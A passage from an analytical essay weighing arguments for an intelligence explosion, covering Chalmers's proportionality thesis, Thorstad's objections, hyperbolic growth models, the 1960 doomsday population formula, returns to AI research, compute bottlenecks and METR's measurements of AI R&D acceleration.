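Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops machines from using an ability they have. If machines prove unable to design better machines, they lack the ability and the third premise is false. Evidence of steep diminishing returns would therefore count against the argument, while a war that ended AI research would not. In a post for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci read "absent defeaters" more loosely, as "absent anything that may get in the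 way". That reading would make the argument almost empty, since anything possible will happen if nothing gets in its way.

Chalmers admitted that the line between defeaters and other obstacles is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. A defender of the argument could exploit this by waiting until a shortage of chips stops progress and then calling it a defeater. Readers can fairly ask in advance which obstacles would count as defeaters.

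The clause also separates the argument from a claim of inevitability. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) observed that it makes superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable", and how likely depends on how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers thought that motives were the most probable obstacle. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Their view was a guess about politics, which a theory of intelligence could not confirm.

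The physicist Frank Tipler's argument for a singularity allows no defeaters. By Chalmers's account, Tipler argued that the universe must end in a kind of collapse that only an intelligent process could bring about, and that carbon-based life could not survive that long, so physics requires a singularity. Chalmers did not claim the expertise to judge the physics, though he expected most physicists to question it. His own objection doesn't depend on the physics. AI at or below the human level might be able to bring about the collapse, so the argument doesn't show that superintelligence is necessary.

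### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supported his third premise by describing a chain of machines that starts with the first one more intelligent than any human. If that machine can design a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeds its own designer, and every later machine can do the same, the chain must eventually reach superintelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the steps might keep shrinking, so that the machines' intelligence approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, because each step has to be at least as large as the first. He was right about the logic, but someone still has to show that machines could produce such a chain.

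David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and suggested that it might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems aren't better designers, or because returns diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every generation instead gained 10%, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

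His evidence for the thesis is brief. He thought that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably produce breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%. Even among humans, relatively small differences in design ability seem to make a large difference to what people design. He compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important.

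Thorstad objects that this example is a single point on a curve and can't show what the rest of the curve looks like. He also objects that the point is unusually favourable, because Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can grant that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Chalmers did say that the thesis need not hold for all systems or forever, and that a limited number of steps would be enough. But even at a steady 10%, his argument needs dozens of steps, and the Turing example covers only one.

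Thorstad also objects that Chalmers infers design ability from intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was, Thorstad says, but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. Chalmers had already partly answered this by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". That version applies to any ability, such as programming, if systems with more of it can build systems with more still. But the Turing example then requires Turing's machines to have had some design ability of their own, which Thorstad doubts. He also questions whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small, and the computer is evidence that it was large.

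I think these objections succeed against the example.

They do not refute the thesis itself. Testing it would require measuring how well each AI system in a series can do AI research and recording how much each one improved the next.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers another way to test the thesis. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one of the things that teachers do, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone believes its conclusion. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the brain's capacity sets a limit. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can say that designing AI is different, but they then have to show that proportionality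 holds for AI even though it fails for teaching.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's objections to the Turing example belong to a wider case against rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence. He starts from the principle that an implausible claim needs strong evidence. This burden of proof increases with the predicted speed of growth. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Doubling every two years would be fast enough for Chalmers, who allowed decades, but people who expect superintelligence within months need much stronger evidence.

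Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, he argues, because the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. The best reply is that progress slows only if research effort fails to keep up with the difficulty. In Thorstad's own example, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, but Moore's Law held because companies put in far more labour and money. If AI systems do the research, each advance also adds to the supply of researchers, and whether that is enough depends on how fast the supply grows compared with the difficulty.

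Thorstad then turns to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation but not the rest, the whole computation can become at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity also take time. Chalmers argued that speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence, and imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But the project also had to produce enriched uranium and plutonium in enormous plants, and faster thinking would not have made the plants run thousands of times faster. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to an explosion within days, but a weaker one to Chalmers's schedule, which leaves decades to build things.

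The fourth reason is physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and that circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them. Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits but saw little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum. A limit far above the human level would stop an intelligence explosion only after it had produced superintelligence.

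Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in players' Elo ratings, and he reports a similar pattern in weather prediction and protein folding. This pattern depends partly on the units. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty, noting that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Proponents also need to name a measure, because "proportionate" gains in intelligence have no meaning without one. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became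 33 million times as intelligent.

Each reason mixes principle with fact in different proportions.

| Reason | What holds in principle | What depends on facts that may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Implausible claims need strong evidence | How implausible self-improvement looks once AI systems help with AI research |
| Ideas become harder to find | A sensible search makes the easy discoveries first | How quickly AI research becomes harder; Thorstad's main figures concern drugs, crops and chips |
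| Bottlenecks | A step that nobody can speed up limits the whole process | Which steps those are, and whether algorithms are already close to the best possible |
| Physical limits | Growth cannot continue forever with finite resources | How far away the limits are, and what new chips and factories can do |
| Intelligence lags behind computing power | Very little, since this is an observed pattern | Which tasks and measures people use, and how newer systems perform on them |

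We can conclude from the principles that an intelligence explosion would have to end, but we need the facts to tell whether it would end early. Thorstad first circulated the paper in 2022, so some of his facts are old by the standards of AI. He called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in that version but "undersupported" in the published abstract, which fits his reasons better.

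### Arguments that it cannot happen

Claims of impossibility also have premises that their authors leave out. Searle's argument about biological minds is, in outline:

1. Having a mind depends on biological processes of the right kind.
2. A computer does not have these processes.
3. Therefore, a computer has no mind, even if it behaves exactly as if it had one.

The argument that machines lack minds seems to rule out a singularity, but it does so only with the further premise that a system without a mind cannot design better systems. Nothing in the argument supports that premise. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argues that if machines produce apparently superintelligent work, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

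The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues against quickly setting aside the question of whether an AI system is conscious and wants things, because the answer affects what people should predict. That may well be true of a machine's motives, including any motive to build a successor. In Chalmers's terms, the answer would affect how likely defeaters are, but not the machine's ability to design.

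Other arguments rest on the limits of computation. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer program can reproduce. Chalmers replied that his own argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer, so engineers might build machines that use the same processes. Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a superintelligence could belong to it too.

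An essay in the magazine Persuasion calls intelligence a subjective judgment, more like beauty or virtue. If so, neither the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence nor its denial has a definite meaning. The essay adds that virtually all processes reach a point where no further improvement is possible. This would rule out superintelligence only if self-improvement reached that point before producing superintelligence, and the general rule gives no reason to think it will.

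### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one thing

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more careful version of this objection. In September 2026, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he declined a public debate with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and set out his views in an open letter. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, but still held that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

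Alexander replied that his argument doesn't depend on anything so philosophical. He said that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will exceed human intelligence. He reminded Pinker of earlier doubts about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. The two had also disagreed in 2022, when Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities, as Aaronson (2022) recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*.

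Alexander also has evidence that abilities are correlated. Models that are better at translation tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, and he cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because "large" can mean tall, heavy or wide. A cruise ship is bigger than any person, even though it may be unclear whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one.

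This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can compare machines with people. Pinker is right that present systems are uneven. Alexander agrees, but expects continued improvement to carry even their weakest abilities past the human level. Whether it does depends on where progress levels off. Alexander accepts that it eventually will, and says there is no compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt Pinker's confidence that the limit is near, and also to be cautious about how far machines will surpass people.

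Even if Alexander is right, he has supported only the premise that AI will surpass humans. Steady improvement in models built by people with growing budgets does not show that each model will be proportionately better at designing the next. Chalmers's version without the word "intelligence" could still hold if Pinker is right that there is no single scale, because it requires only one ability that amplifies itself. But Chalmers then has to show that other important abilities would grow along with it. Alexander's evidence that abilities rise together helps show this, at least for the models researchers have tested.

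Pinker's remark about observation and experiment raises a separate difficulty, and we can't settle it by ranking models. If AI systems have to wait for experimental results, they face a bottleneck however intelligent they are. How much that would slow them depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting for results.

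## Checking the growth model behind the claim

Anyone who expects AI systems to speed up AI research is assuming a growth curve, even if they never draw it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the "existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself". Readers therefore have to ask separately which curve a claim assumes.

One equation covers the main possibilities:

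dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is whatever is growing, dx/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the overall pace and e sets the shape of the curve. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^e, so e determines how that rate changes as x gets bigger.

- If e is 0, the growth rate stays the same and so does the doubling time. This is exponential growth.
- If e is above 0, the growth rate rises with x and each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. With e at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the doublings take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into two years.
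- If e is below 0, each doubling takes longer than the last. The quantity still grows without limit, only more and more slowly in percentage terms.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop describing the world before the date when its value becomes infinite. The claim's importance depends on how large x grows before the formula fails.

The word "accelerating" obscures the difference between these curves. A quantity that grows from 1 to 2 to 4 in successive years gains more each year, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. Thorstad points out that exponential growth like this is accelerating in absolute terms and steady in relative ones. It is more useful to ask anyone who predicts acceleration how long the last doubling took, how long the next one will take, and why.

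Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion shows how much depends on whether doubling times stay constant or shrink. As Thorstad reports it, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. These figures require each doubling to take about 0.58 times as long as the one before. If every doubling took 7.5 months, the thousandfold increase would need a little over six years. That would still be very fast, but governments could pass laws in six years, which they could hardly do in the last few weeks of Bostrom's curve.

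### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

Curves with very different futures can look almost the same at first. In each row below, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Value of e | Eightfold growth | About a thousandfold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 months | 70 months | 93 months |
| 0 | 36 months | 120 months | Never |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 242 months | Never |

To tell the curves apart after three years of data, an analyst would have to distinguish an eightfold increase in 32 months from one in 36 or 42 months. Measures of AI ability are rarely that precise. By the time the difference is easy to see, what people wanted to predict has mostly happened.

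An S-curve is even harder to recognise early. In the simplest kind, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of its ceiling that x has reached. When x is at 10% of its ceiling, it has room for only about three more doublings, but its growth rate has fallen by just a tenth, a drop that noisy data could easily hide.

Kurzweil accepts that single technologies flatten like this. Fisher and Severini describe his law of accelerating returns as a cascade of S-curves, in which each technology levels off but a successor builds on it and climbs more steeply. Together, the curves trace an exponential. On this description, e is 0 for technology as a whole, and Kurzweil's singularity does not require a point at which growth becomes infinite. Modis instead treats progress as a whole as one S-curve with a ceiling.

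Both accounts can fit the same past, but they differ on what happens when the current technology levels off. Kurzweil's account then needs a successor technology, while Modis expects progress to slow anyway. A list of past successors is weak evidence for Kurzweil, since anyone who looks back from a working computer will find an unbroken chain of technologies that led to it. Technologies that levelled off and stayed there, such as fast passenger aircraft, don't appear on the chart. So it is fair to ask a believer in stacked S-curves which technology comes next and whether anyone has made it work.

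Modis has the opposite problem. Anyone who fits an S-curve to a quantity that is still growing steadily is mostly assuming its ceiling.

### The formula that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* on human population growth. Under their formula, the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they called doomsday.

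Their argument compared people with fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete with each other, so their population grows more slowly as the bottle gets crowded. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might protect itself better against nature and grow faster. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the model as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k close to 1. This is the equation above with e close to 1, so the growth rate per person is roughly proportional to the population.

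Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the model to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. Under this formula each doubling takes about half of the time that is left.

The fit was very good. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, over nearly two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. The three calculated that Charlemagne, with the formula and the population data of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought that they could do it to within about ten. (The exact day was never a serious result. The fit left an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.)

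The table gives the formula's values at the start of each year, with rounded figures for the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For a generation after 1960, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Accounts differ about when that ended. IBTimes UK cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who puts it around 1993, and the economist Javier Birchenall, who thinks the figures made sense until around the 1980s. Willms says the population was still above the curve in 1994. The formula gives 5.6 billion for that year, almost exactly the real number, so the two curves crossed around then.

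Birchenall's earlier date makes sense if we judge the model by the growth rate. The formula implies annual growth of about 1.5% in 1963 and 2.4% in 1985, and still higher rates after that. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then fell. Someone who watched only the total would have seen it stay close to the prediction for thirty years after that peak. Any claim of hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, and a total that is still on schedule doesn't show that the rate is rising.

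"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says in its subtitle that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has over the last two millennia. The paper also proposes cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. It predicts that this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960, so the condition failed in almost exactly the way the paper proposed.

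"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" was still wrong to be so confident. It argued that because technology had kept pace with population for over a hundred generations, it would do so for at least three more, which was largely right. It even included a joke that people's great-great-grandchildren wouldn't starve but would be "squeezed to death". But a hundred generations of large families couldn't show how many children people would want, or be able to avoid having, in 1990.

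The formula also failed when extended backwards, as the authors noticed. It put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Since the formula gives wrong results for times before its data begin, its projections past the end of the data deserve some suspicion too.

### A growth model for AI research

*1960* (Alexander, 2019) connects the population curve with AI. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology supported more people. This loop weakened when population growth slowed in the 1960s. Alexander suggested that AI might revive it, because money could then buy more AI researchers without the wait for people to grow up.

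Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this efficiency by the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train a model of a given ability. If A doubles, they need half as much compute.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* analyses progress in A by weighing the growing supply of AI research against the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

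In a simple version of the model, each doubling of A makes further progress twice as hard, so A's growth rate halves if the research team stays the same. Doubling the research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^r. While people do the research, companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. Once AI does all of it, each doubling of A also doubles the research effort, so the growth rate is multiplied by 2^r ÷ 2, or 2^(r−1). The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(r−1), and r−1 takes the place of e.

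Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and A reaches infinity after about 93 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes three and a half years. A small difference in r therefore leads to very different forecasts.

The 93-month figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, even if r is 1.2. It assumes that doubling the effort more than doubles the pace, which is odd because extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. If doubling the effort exactly doubles the pace, and r is above 1 because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly, the model reaches infinity after about 110 months. The dividing line is r = 1 in both versions.

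Showing that r is below 1 rules out growth that keeps speeding up, but a sudden burst may still be possible. Forethought expects that, soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If r is 0.8 and research effort suddenly rises a hundredfold, progress becomes about forty times faster, so the first doubling takes nine days instead of a year. Each later doubling is slower, but A still grows a thousandfold in about six months. To rule out such a burst, a sceptic also needs a reason why a hundred times as many researchers would produce far less than a hundred times as much research.

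### Estimates of the returns to research

Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). Thorstad's figure of an eighteen-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity comes from this paper. Bloom and colleagues also found research productivity falling everywhere else they looked.

Nobody observes research productivity directly. Economists infer it by comparing the growth in an industry's output per unit of input with the number of researchers, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk that disputes the conclusion. Anything else that holds growth back, such as firms that are slow to use new ideas, will look like a fall in research productivity.

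Even if ideas are getting harder to find, r can be well above 1. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research effort needed to sustain this rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, so r for chip density was about 5. This did not set off an explosion because doubling chip density does not double the effort that goes into chip design. The fact that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't settle whether an explosion would follow, and a sceptic also has to say how much harder they are getting to find.

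For AI, analysts can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in A and assume that research effort, both staff and chips, also triples each year. Their r is therefore 1, exactly on the dividing line. They list other published estimates of the gain in A, and applying the same assumption about effort to those gives a wide spread:

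| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | r if research effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The figures for effort are uncertain too. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, but not all staff are researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute the companies use to run AI systems that do research. The data are too imprecise to support an argument that depends on r being clearly above or clearly below 1.

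The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is good evidence against reading the recent acceleration as an explosion, since companies could have bought it by spending more. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the price of research might change a great deal once software does most of it.

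### Whether compute is a bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so research takes chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If a company had a million automated researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

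Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that labour and compute matter equally today, and that AI increases the supply of research labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. Total research effort rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, effort only doubles, and even unlimited labour could not raise it further.

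Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that an intelligence explosion needs an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour above 1, as well as improvement that outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their baseline model, compute and labour substitute for each other easily, but in a second model, which accounts for the size of experiments at the frontier, they do not. The difference depends on whether a small experiment can show what will work in a very large model. If it can, clever researchers can use fewer chips, but if they have to test ideas near full scale, their experiments need more compute with each generation of models. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much each team achieves.

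*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that a growing automated workforce could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, though it describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. It also acknowledges that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work and that limits on compute or data may slow progress.

Another objection is that most of these models count research labour as a quantity, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT model. This is hard to believe. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it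 does per chip on those tasks. Cheaper copies help only with the tasks that AI can already do. The objection can help either side. If quality matters more than numbers, a million mediocre systems may achieve little, but one outstanding system may achieve more than any count of researchers would suggest.

### How strong the loop is now

The simple model assumed that AI does all the research. It doesn't yet, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is at present. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", which people use in too many ways, and look for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems alone could make progress speed up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

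returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI ability × gain in AI ability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 and measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from a model's results on many benchmarks. Doubling training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With those values, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. At about that rate, a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which doubles algorithmic efficiency and so brings the next 4.5 points.

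Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points, and its engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, and the loop runs down unless people keep adding to it.

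Small changes to the inputs change this result a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a survey they cite reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. Published numbers can therefore support either answer.

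Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more confident that the loop is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calculation above, the loop falls short by less than a factor of two with the engineers' figure and by a factor of about seven with the lowest survey figure. Much of the difference between the two assessments could therefore come from how far one trusts people's reports of their own productivity. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

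Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In a METR note (2026), they called their calibration very loose and a first draft. They found none of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point has probably also been rising. According to their paper, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Smith reports that METR, in a later assessment of Anthropic, attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI. An average over the past two years can therefore be below the threshold while the newest models are closer to it or past it.

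### What the models leave out

The equations treat AI ability as one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues show what could happen if there are two separate abilities. AI systems might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but remain much worse at work that is harder to check. The loop would then speed up progress in the first ability while the second, which matters more to the rest of the economy, lagged behind. This acceleration would be real but too narrow to produce superintelligence by itself, though it might still lead there if the improved algorithms helped with everything else.

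The loop can also speed up and then stop, if AI can improve only some stages of training and the others become the bottleneck. Some methods can yield only limited gains. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, so a few quarters of unusually fast progress would not show that e will stay above 0.

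Another doubtful assumption is that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. There is evidence that many algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case where better algorithms bring no further gain in ability until someone builds more data centres. Automated researchers could then produce better designs that nobody has the chips to use. Data may limit progress in a similar way if models need new material to learn from as well as better methods.

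Other omissions make the models underestimate acceleration. The 15% threshold holds compute fixed, but better AI earns money that companies spend on more chips. This loop is slower than the research loop because factories and power stations take time to build, but it can keep progress accelerating even when the research loop is too weak to do so alone.

The calculations also don't account for people changing their minds about the inputs, such as data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to press figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They list political and social barriers among the best evidence against an acceleration but don't try to quantify them.

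## Comparing the claim with what AI systems can do now

The inputs to these growth models have to be measured, but people who argue about the singularity often cite measurements of other things. For example, a high score on a mathematics test shows that an AI system is good at mathematics, but it is weak evidence that the system speeds up research at the company that built it, and weaker evidence that research will keep getting faster. The table pairs some common claims with the relevant measurements.

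| Claim | What bears on it | What people often cite instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do two days' work by itself | The time horizon, at a success rate high enough for the job | A single impressive demonstration |
| AI is improving faster than before | The slope of a capabilities index over several years | One record score |
| AI has taken over AI research | The share of research that AI does without people | The share of code that AI writes |
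| AI is speeding up AI research | The pace of progress before and after, with other causes ruled out | Researchers' impressions of their own productivity |
| An intelligence explosion has begun | Repeated increases in the pace, each one caused by better AI | One increase in the pace |

### Time horizons, the capabilities index and AI's share of research

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed such a scale because AI systems soon ace almost every new test, and their scores on one test aren't comparable with their scores on the next. METR's original study therefore combined three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks take software developers between 1 and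 30 seconds, and the longest are problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected the values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. In November, METR's update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

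A system with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so it can't do every two-day job. The tasks are also mostly software problems with a clear test of success, which real work often lacks. When METR (2025) tried an AI agent on a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. That agent is old now, but the difference between passing tests and doing acceptable work is still a reason for caution about any horizon.

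Epoch's capabilities index is a broader measure. GPT-5 scored 150 on it, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch gives for the period since September 2024. If doubling training compute is worth about 4.5 points, then 14 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute almost ninefold each year, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in equivalent compute. But the index can't show whether a model could run a research project, because short questions with known answers don't test that.

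Estimates of AI's share of AI research come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the research would go only about a third faster. But AI also helps with work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger.

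### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these three measures shows how much AI is speeding up a company's research. Someone has to look inside the company to find that out, as METR did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. The team had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and internal forecasts, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic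 and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good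 reason to withhold the evidence, but readers still have to trust METR on much of its case.

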